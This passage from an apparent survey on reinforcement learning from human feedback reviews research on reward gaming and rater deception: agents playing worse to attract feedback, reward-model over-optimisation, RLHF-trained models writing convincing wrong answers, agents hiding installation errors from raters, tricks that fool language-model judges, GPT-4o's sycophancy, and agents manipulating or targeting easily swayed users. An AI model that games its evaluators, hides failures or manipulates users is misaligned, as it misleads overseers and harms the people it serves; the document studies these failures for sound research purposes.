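The advantage function, which COACH uses as its model of feedback, predicts this pattern. In the nine-cell grid, the advantage of stepping up from the centre was 2 for an agent that always stepped left and 0 for one that always stepped up. For an agent that steps up with probability p and left otherwise, it is

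A = 2(1 − p)

The praise for the step therefore shrinks gradually, to only 0.2 at p = 0.9. MacGlashan and colleagues call this diminishing returns. It saves trainers effort, because they don't need to keep praising what the agent has already learned.

The sign of the feedback can change as well. If three actions are worth −4, −3 and −2, the middle one has an advantage of +1 for an agent that always takes the worst and −1 for an agent that always takes the best. A trainer can therefore reward a mediocre action as a step in the right direction and punish it once the agent has improved, without being inconsistent.

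Advantages have another property that matters for monitoring. V is the average of Q over the agent's own choices, so the average advantage is always zero:

Σ π(s, a) A(s, a) = 0

If a trainer gave exact advantages as feedback, the average would be zero both for a flawless agent and for a hopeless one that never changed, so it would not measure how well the agent was doing. Cobot's falling reward is consistent with this, but also with boredom among its trainers.

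Real trainers must judge the policy from recent behaviour, which could create another kind of positive circuit. Suppose a trainer gives +1 when an agent improves and −0.5 when it slips back. An agent that keeps slipping and recovering gains 0.5 per cycle, while one that stays competent gains nothing. The dog experiment showed little sign of such an imbalance. The average rating was +9.8 when the dog's earlier behaviour was bad and −10.8 when it was good. But different people gave those ratings, and they concerned a single step.

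### What COACH learns from other kinds of feedback

COACH's guarantee depends on people giving advantages, and a designer can't know in advance whether they will. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined two other kinds of feedback. Under one-step reward, the trainer judges only the immediate result and leaves the agent to add up future rewards. Under policy feedback, the trainer gives 1 if the action matches the intended policy and 0 if it doesn't. They analyzed the version of COACH that also credits feedback to earlier actions, which is the version the TurtleBot used.

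This version of COACH can learn the wrong policy under one-step reward because its update treats the discount factor γ as 1, whatever its actual value. In the paper's example, going left gives rewards of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 immediately. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. With γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH learns to go left.

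Shah and colleagues claim that COACH fails for the same reason under policy feedback, but they give no separate example. Their abstract also lists advantage feedback among the problem cases, but the body of the paper accepts that COACH should converge with that feedback, so the result is narrower than the abstract suggests.

Shah and colleagues' corrected algorithm, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback if the trainer is consistent. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, it did well with all three, while TAMER did badly with one-step reward. No people took part, and Shah and colleagues note that human trainers don't typically give one-step reward.

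The proof for policy feedback also assumes that the agent can go on collecting 1s forever. In the nine-cell grid, reaching the goal ends the attempt. At γ = 0.9, an agent that goes up and then right collects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If it steps up, back down and up again without end, it collects

1 + 0 + 0.9² + 0 + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.3

An algorithm that maximises the discounted total would favour the loop, so correcting the discounting does not remove the problem of positive circuits.

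### Getting more feedback by doing worse

When feedback dwindles, an agent has little to learn from. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) cites several TAMER studies in which people gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues ran two experiments on what affects how much feedback people give, both with TAMER agents that played Tetris.

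The first tested whether people cut back on feedback because they think the teaching is done. Twenty-seven people knew that the agent was learning from them, while 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. The two groups responded about equally often, and the data favoured "no difference" over a difference by more than four to one, although some of the researchers had expected the teachers to give much less feedback once the agent played reasonably well.

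In the second experiment, some agents played worse when feedback dropped. The program measured how often the trainer had responded, giving most weight to the last few moves. If someone who had responded to every move skipped one, the measure fell from 1 to 0.2. The lower it was, the more likely the agent was to choose a move it predicted the trainer would dislike. Thirty people trained these agents, and 19 trained ordinary ones that always chose the move with the highest predicted feedback. Another 30 trained agents whose bad moves depended on a different trainer's feedback, so these trainers' own responses had no effect on how often their agents played badly.

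Knox and colleagues conclude that an agent can get more feedback by performing worse when feedback drops, but their evidence is weak. Across all 79 people, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. A difference appeared only among trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines a game, and it was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). That analysis kept 16 of the 19 people with ordinary agents but only 10 of the 30 whose agents reacted to drops in feedback. People who succeeded with these harder-to-train agents may have been more diligent from the start.

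Playing badly on purpose also did not help the agents learn. In the full sample, ordinary agents learned to clear more lines than either of the other groups (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024), even though the researchers switched off the deliberate bad moves for the test. Knox and colleagues suspect that the extra feedback mostly helped the agents tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, or that frustrated trainers gave worse feedback.

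*Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014) describes a study of 85 Facebook users. When trainers could see how their agent ranked against their friends' agents, they trained for longer and gave more feedback, and their agents played better. Adding notifications raised the average training time again but did not improve the agents further.

Knox and colleagues programmed the Tetris agents to play badly to get attention, but a learning agent could discover this tactic itself if the amount of feedback counted towards its reward, perhaps because the designers wanted to keep trainers engaged. Suppose a right move earns 1, a wrong move earns 0, and any response from the trainer earns w. A flawless agent that gets a response to one move in ten earns 1 + 0.1w per move. An agent that makes a mistake every fifth move and gets a response to half its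 moves earns 0.8 + 0.5w, which is more when w is above 0.5. Punishing the mistakes would add to the agent's reward, because a punishment is also a response.

### Rewards meant for the next action

Even steady feedback can mislead an algorithm about which action the trainer has in mind. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 18 people taught Sophie, a virtual robot, to bake a cake. They used a mouse to send rewards between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. The instructions described these rewards as feedback and said that participants could not tell Sophie what to do.

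Even so, fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, before it had been of any use. Thomaz and colleagues interpret these rewards as guidance, meaning "use this next". Many participants said in interviews that they had used object rewards to point out what Sophie should attend to, which supports this reading. For eight people, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the last object Sophie had used.

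The learning algorithm ignored which object the trainer had clicked and applied every reward to what had just happened. Suppose that Sophie has turned to face the shelf and the trainer rewards the bowl so that she will pick it up. The algorithm credits the turn. If the trainer does this every time, Sophie can learn to keep turning away and back again for more reward instead of picking up the bowl.

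People also changed how they taught as they learned how the robot responded. Many stopped giving object rewards after seeing that these made no difference. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, participants said they had realised that their feedback was helping, even when the robot did not react at once. Feedback doesn't always fade, and researchers who plan for a steady decline could mistake participants' growing confidence in the agent for better performance.

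Thomaz and colleagues proposed a separate button for guidance, to distinguish messages about the future from messages about the past. According to Li and colleagues, Thomaz and Breazeal later found that agents did better when trainers could advise on actions as well as give reward.

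## Behaviour that looks right to the evaluator but is not

Even when feedback is honest and consistent, an agent can exploit mistakes made by the raters or by the reward model fitted to their answers. In one early example, a simulated robot hand learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) traces the case to a 2017 report by Amodei and colleagues, whose raters had misinterpreted the hand's movement. From a single camera angle, a hand in front of a ball can appear to be holding it.

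*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one set of tests it collected them all at the start. Some agents trained this way on the video game Pong avoided losing points but did not score any. They kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A program made the comparisons in these tests by picking the clip with the higher game score, so the failure did not come from a rater's mistake. But the clips showed only an agent at the beginning of its training, and the reward model fitted to them captured only part of the true reward.

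More comparisons would have corrected the reward model for Pong, since the later clips would have shown rallies that scored no points. For the hand, raters would have kept favouring the same trick because they still couldn't see what was wrong.

### Where the reward model has no data

Training changes the agent's behaviour to raise the predicted reward, and the easiest way to raise it may be a behaviour that no rater has compared with another. The reward model still scores that behaviour, and the score can be far too high.

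*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the damage done by optimising against an imperfect reward model. This required the true reward at every stage of training, and asking people would have cost too much. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true reward. They used these scores to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs written by a language model. They then fitted smaller reward models to these choices and optimised answers against them. Because the gold scores were correct by definition, any shortfall in the true reward was due to the smaller model.

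They tracked how far optimisation had moved the policy from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(a) log (π(a) / π₀(a))

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the new one, and the sum runs over everything the agent could do. If an agent in the nine-cell grid begins by choosing each of the four moves equally often and ends by always going up, the KL divergence for that cell is log 4, or about 1.39. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed the curve

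R = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain over the starting policy, α sets how fast the gain grows and β how fast it fades. The gold reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the smaller model's score keeps climbing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the range in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward, which here means everything beyond the peak.

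Setting the slope of the curve to zero puts the peak at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd

With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, a KL divergence of about 7.4. The gain falls to 0.98 by a KL divergence of 25 and to zero by 55, where the agent is no better than before training. If β were 0.4, the gain would peak at 1.79, at a KL divergence of about 20. In the experiments, α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, so the advantage of larger reward models under reinforcement learning came from differences in β.

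Over-optimisation can happen without any training. If an experimenter samples n answers from the agent and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, the gold reward follows R = d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data.

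Part of the shortfall is ordinary noise. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer with a predicted reward 2 above average then has, on average, a true reward only 1 above average, because selecting high scores also selects positive errors. However, this kind of noise would only slow the rise in true reward. To explain a fall, the errors must have a different distribution or depend on the behaviour, for instance by growing as the agent moves away from the data.

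The number of comparisons also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not. Ten participants would have to make 200 comparisons each to reach 2,000. But that threshold comes from language models, and simpler tasks may need fewer. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots almost as well with 700 human comparisons per task as with the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of data size, so people running a small trial can't use their curves to decide how long it is safe to train.

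*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that adjust the policy directly to fit the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the evidence supports the general shape more than the exact equation.

### Keeping the agent near its data

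A common safeguard is to penalise the agent for moving away from its starting policy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective, in which the agent maximises

average predicted reward − τ × KL

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective makes each behaviour's probability proportional to π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/τ), where r(a) is the predicted reward. Suppose that the starting policy uses a certain trick once in a thousand attempts, and that the reward model scores the trick 5 points above everything else. With τ = 1, the trained agent uses it 13 per cent of the time. With τ = 0.5, it does so 96 per cent of the time.

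The penalty applies equally to tricks and to real improvements. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, and it acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty can keep an agent from going past the point where the gold reward peaks, but someone still has to find that point using a measure of the goal other than the reward model.

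Fresh feedback can correct the reward model. Christiano and colleagues kept asking for comparisons as the agent changed, at a rate that halved each time the number of training steps doubled. They also chose clips on which several reward models disagreed, though in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. A small trial that uses up its raters' time in the first session can't collect comparisons on behaviour the agent learns later.

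### Raters who approve wrong answers

Fresh feedback helps only if raters recognise the fault. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a language model with a reward model fitted to people's judgments.

In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run the code. Each task used 250 questions, and the raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model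 before or after training.

Wen and colleagues computed the training reward automatically instead of getting it from these raters. For reading, they used two reward models, one fitted to earlier ratings of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the task's two simplest tests. They chose this rule to imitate the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

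| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Rater error, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

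Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase means the wrong answers became more convincing.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. Nine of the ten still made more errors on the trained model's programs. With so few students, the result was only just significant (p = 0.049).

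In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the task's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the task's tests but failed the first test its rater wrote. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their tests. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled raters far less often.

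Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the reading experiment's code and found serious problems. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model received a passage cut so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of questions could not be answered from it, according to a check with GPT-4o. In Chandna and colleagues' reruns, trained models gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

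They then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the proxy reward rose. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human ratings.

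Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that leaving out the passage was realistic because people with little time can't check every answer against a long text. If so, the reading experiment shows what happens when the source of the reward can't check the answers, a narrower finding than the title of their paper suggests. The programming result is less affected. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

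### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues worked out what an agent learns from raters who judge well but see only some of its behaviour. Let G be the true return of a run and G_obs the return a rater would expect after seeing the visible part. A reward model fitted to enough comparisons will lead the agent to maximise average G_obs instead of average G. The rater overestimates a run by E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) or underestimates it by E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

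Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the agent with the policy that has the highest true return. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better than the best policy and raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, raters underestimate the agent less than they would the best policy, but its true return is lower because it gives up too much to look good. Neither definition requires the agent to have any intent.

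Their examples involve an agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. To put made-up numbers on one of them, suppose that three attempts in four succeed and that a success is worth 4. A failure with an error message is worth −4. A failure with the message hidden is worth −6, since the user won't know that anything needs repair. Not trying is worth 0. The true values are

errors shown: 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2

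errors hidden: 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−6) = 1.5

After a hidden failure, the log is empty, as it would be if the agent had never tried. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure values the run at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. To this rater, a policy of hiding errors looks worth

0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−1.2) = 2.7

which is more than 2, so the agent learns to hide them. This is deceptive inflation. It would stop only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds.

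Overjustification can arise when a successful action produces no message. Suppose that an installation always succeeds and is worth 4, but having to read a detailed log reduces the value to the rater by 1. Installing quietly is then worth 4, installing with the log 3, and skipping the job 0. A rater who thinks an empty log means success half the time values it at 2, so the agent learns to produce the detailed log. If the rater thinks an empty log means success more than 75 per cent of the time, the agent no longer benefits from producing the detailed log, but skipping the job then looks exactly as good as installing quietly. No level of trust solves the problem, because the rater sees the same empty log in both cases.

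Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly the best. The reason is that, averaged over a policy's runs,

apparent return = true return + E⁺ − E⁻

If a policy looks better to raters than the best policy but is truly worse, they must overestimate its return more or underestimate it less, which makes E⁺ − E⁻ larger for that policy. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who choose by expected return with some random error, so neither carelessness nor a shortage of data explains the mistaken ranking. The proof doesn't show how much true return is lost, which depends on the task and on what raters assume about the parts they can't see.

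One remedy is to give the learning algorithm a model of what raters infer from what they see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases. The ordinary method never found the best policy, while the corrected one found it in three, though they attribute one of these to luck. No people took part, and the researchers gave the algorithm the simulated rater's exact beliefs. In a real trial, they would have to estimate these beliefs, which can differ between raters.

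### Which loopholes an agent finds

Evaluators have many blind spots, and an agent won't necessarily find all of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which one a small language model would exploit first as it trained on maths problems, with another language model as judge. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that contains only an opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such tricks, Lyu and colleagues calculated what they call exposure, which is the rate at which the model produced the trick before training multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it.

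Each training step used 256 answers. A trick that appears in 2 per cent of them and fools the judge 60 per cent of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3 per cent and fools the judge 90 per cent of the time earns about 0.7, so training reinforces it more slowly even though the judge is more likely to accept it. The model exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it also the one the judge was most likely to accept.

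The model rarely used these tricks by itself (only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of them), so Lyu and colleagues added them to its earlier training data. In three runs without the added tricks, no exploitation appeared. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, because the algorithm scores each answer against seven others to the same problem, and a trick raises an answer's score most when the answers without tricks fail.

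When one trick is blocked, the model may exploit another. Lyu and colleagues did four further runs, each with a rule that rejected one trick. In three of the four runs, exposure correctly predicted which of the other tricks the model would exploit first.

Multiplying how often the agent tries a trick by how often the judge accepts it should also apply to human raters, since a trick earns nothing if either is zero. The measured rates will not carry over, because people would reject a lone bracket and may start to notice a trick after seeing it several times. Lyu and colleagues also checked each trick on 471 problems per judge, far too many for ten raters, who would soon recognise the pattern. In the main runs, each trick earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation set in. A reward model can give that many without anyone watching, whereas a live trainer has a chance to spot the trick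 and stop praising it.

The other experiments with model judges have similar limits. Gao and colleagues' gold model shows how a fitted reward model diverges from its rater's judgments, but not where human raters make mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward, so an agent that learned to fool GPT-4 would have seemed to improve.

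### Giving raters more to go on

Tools do not help raters much if they use them to make the same checks that the agent has learned to pass. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run the programs, but they mostly relied on simple tests, which the agent had been rewarded for passing in training. Harder tests, written by someone who hasn't seen the training reward, would be a better check. Wen and colleagues also list ways for language models to help raters, such as splitting up a task, criticising an answer or debating it, but note that most studies of these methods have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

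There is clearer evidence for giving the evaluator the missing information. In Chandna and colleagues' reruns, providing the full passage raised accuracy from near chance to 72 per cent. The reruns used a reward model and gave the agent the passage too, so they don't show how much human raters would gain. Where providing full information every time is impractical, Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgments of the visible part with a few judgments of the whole run. For the robot hand, that could mean showing raters a second camera angle on some of the clips.

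Software can measure some things that raters can't see. The standard versions of Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks penalised large torques, the turning forces in the joints. The researchers removed this penalty because raters can't see torque in a video, but that would be a poor solution for a real robot, whose motors wear out. A program could instead record the torque and subtract a penalty from the predicted reward, leaving raters to judge only the movement.

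## Agents that change or select the people who rate them

The robot hand that seemed to hold a ball fooled its raters without changing how they would judge the next clip. An agent that talks to its raters or works alongside them can also raise its reward by flattering them, changing what they want, behaving differently towards those who are easy to please, or interfering with how their feedback is recorded. The agent doesn't need to plan any of this, because its reward rises whether its work improves or the rater becomes easier to satisfy.

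### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

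The effect of such a mixture depends on the weights. Suppose that a frank answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.2 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. If thumbs have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

frank: 1 − 0.8w

flattering: 0.7 + 0.1w

Training favours the flattering answer once w is above one third, even though the main signal still prefers the frank one.

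Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the A/B test users had liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because flattery that raised the training reward could also improve the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that were among the test's measures.

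OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

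That first account gave the cause as too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer one says only that the thumbs signal, along with changes to memory and fresher data, may have contributed. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so the signal's contribution is plausible but unmeasured.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examined how sycophantic models affect their users. In its live experiment, 800 people from the survey site Prolific each talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o, chosen at random. One version was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. The paper concludes that sycophancy reduces people's prosocial intentions and makes them more dependent on the model. If it does increase dependence, it could also shift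 the feedback, because people who come back more often supply more of the ratings.

The researchers compared the sycophantic model with a disapproving one rather than a neutral one, so the criticism could explain part of any difference. They also made the model sycophantic through instructions rather than training on feedback, although they checked that commercial models endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic model did.

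Changes of this kind are hard to detect in a small trial. With 400 people in each group, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. With ten people in each group, the difference would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations to give the same chance.

### Learning who is easy to please

Flattery that works on one person may annoy another, so an agent that can tell them apart can get higher ratings from both. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this using language models instead of people to play the users and supply the ratings. The agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its makers had already trained to behave safely. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained it to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly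 rated ones less likely.

They began with users who were all "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. Within a few rounds, the agent learned a different exploit in each of four settings:

- Users who felt drawn to drugs, theft or violence received encouragement.
- Users who asked for a booking heard that it had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error they couldn't see.
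- Users who were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, received advice that left out the risks.
- Users with political opinions received strong agreement, however extreme the opinion.

In the smoking setting, users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. The booking result is more plausible, because users who can't see an error message might thank an agent for a booking that doesn't exist.

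Williams and colleagues then made most users in the first setting independent-minded people who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by clues in the background text about each user. Some of these texts implied that the user was gullible, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint and kept other differences between the groups.

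A simple calculation shows why averages are a poor check on this. Suppose that 98 per cent of users give +1 for sound advice and −1 for encouragement, and that the other 2 per cent do the opposite. The average rating is then

sound advice for everyone: 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96

encouragement for everyone: 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96

encouragement for the 2 per cent only: 1

Targeting raises the average by only 0.04, which would look like a slight improvement in the service.

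Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix examples from public safety datasets into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the agent's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so the agent looked safer than it was. Even without the safety data, an agent that had learned to target 2 per cent of users scored no differently on these tests from the untrained model.

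The other remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions was consistently the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the agent from falsely claiming success, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This is harder to recognise as harmful. In the drug and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the agent learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

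The researchers also let the agent write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so reading an agent's reasoning would not reliably reveal the problem.

It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a trial with people. The first setting had 76,800 possible opening messages, enough for even 2 per cent of users to supply plenty of examples, whereas 2 per cent of a fifty-person trial is one person. But one person can give a great deal of feedback, as Cobot's User M did, and an agent that learns a separate policy for each user would not need feedback from anyone else.

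Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are less exposed to manipulation than users, because a model usually has no information about who will rate it. A small trial can copy this by withholding names, histories and earlier conversations from the agent, but this gives up personalisation, which may be the purpose of the trial. In live training, the agent can still pick up clues from the person's behaviour, which can't be withheld.

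### Changing what a person wants

An agent can also get more reward by making its users easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind, which the agent can change.

In their main example, an agent can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one earns −100. It also turns him into a believer, and each later one earns +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, the total reward after n conspiracy theories is

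−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

An agent that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert Bob. With an unlimited horizon and a discount factor γ, converting him has the higher discounted return whenever γ is above 0.5. Each +100 is his honest opinion when he gives it, so a check for false or careless feedback would not flag it.

Shortening the agent's horizon would protect Bob but can cause harm in other cases. Clickbait, for example, raises a user's satisfaction immediately but lowers trust later, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will always choose it. An agent that looks further ahead may avoid it, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

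The numbers in Bob's example could also describe a student who dislikes a subject until a teacher wins them over. Going by the original preferences seems obviously right for Bob, but less so for the student. Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer can't tell welcome influence from manipulation by the mathematics alone, and so has to decide whose judgement counts. They compared eight possible objectives for the agent.

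| Whose judgement the agent serves | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards changing the person, as with Bob |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so changing Bob pays even in one step |
| The person's at the start | Can hold people to views they have outgrown |
| The one the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on helping people improve their views beyond that |
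| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the agent able to do little or nothing |
| The person's at the next step only | Permits clickbait and limits what the agent can do |
| One that the designer selects as correct | Requires the designer to know which one is correct |
| Every one the person could come to have, none of them worse off than without the agent | Often permits only inaction |

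Carroll and colleagues place TAMER in the first row because trainers respond as they feel at the time, and training on comparisons in the second because raters judge behaviour after it has happened. Fitting a reward model once and then optimising it comes closest to the third row.

An agent that serves a person's original wishes may still change them. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him in it, even though he would later rate each step at −10.

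Carroll and colleagues assumed that the designer knows exactly how people's preferences change. A small trial would have to estimate this. To separate the agent's influence from changes that would have happened anyway, it would also need a comparison group that doesn't use the agent.

### Choosing whom to ask

An agent can raise its average rating by affecting who rates it, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten participants rate an agent, six at +0.5 and four at −0.5, for an average of 0.1. If the agent annoys the four until they drop out, the average rises to 0.5. It is even easier for an agent to get the answer that earns a reward if it can choose which participants to ask.

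Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave a precise account of the problem. Their agent learns what its reward function should be while it is already acting to maximise it. Let h be the full history of what the agent did and saw, and R a possible reward function. The learning process is a rule that gives each R a probability P(R | h). It is riggable if the expected reward function,

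Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R,

depends on the policy π, where the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. In other words, the agent can push the lesson in a direction it chooses.

A stronger safeguard is for the process to be uninfluenceable. This means that facts about the environment μ fix how likely each reward function is, and the history serves only as evidence about those facts:

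P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both terms with a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as its goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the parents always agree and the child doesn't know what they think, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent would give the same answer. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask.

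The child will do this even when it is worse by either standard. Suppose there is a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career follows. Asking her lowers the banker score from 10 to 9 and the doctor score from 1 to 0. The child still asks her, because the child compares 9 as a banker with 1 as a doctor.

When Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of this problem, some learned to ask neither parent. Both parents in this case would have said "doctor". An agent that hadn't asked treated the two careers as equally likely, so it expected 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 from going straight for the banker's money, with 0.1 being the cost of a step. Asking would have left it with less than 1. Going for the money was worth −0.1 by the correct standard.

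A process can also be influenceable without being riggable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The choice of parent then doesn't shift the expected goal, but it still affects which goal the agent ends up with. In the grid, the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct, but the agents asked the father because he was nearer. These agents expected a reward of 5.2 but earned only 2.45 by the mother's standard. Agents that went to the mother earned 5.0.

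Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy, in which the agent pursues the goal that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. They compare this to telling the agent to maximise whatever someone would have written in an envelope if no one had switched the agent on. The agent then gains nothing by tampering with the real envelope.

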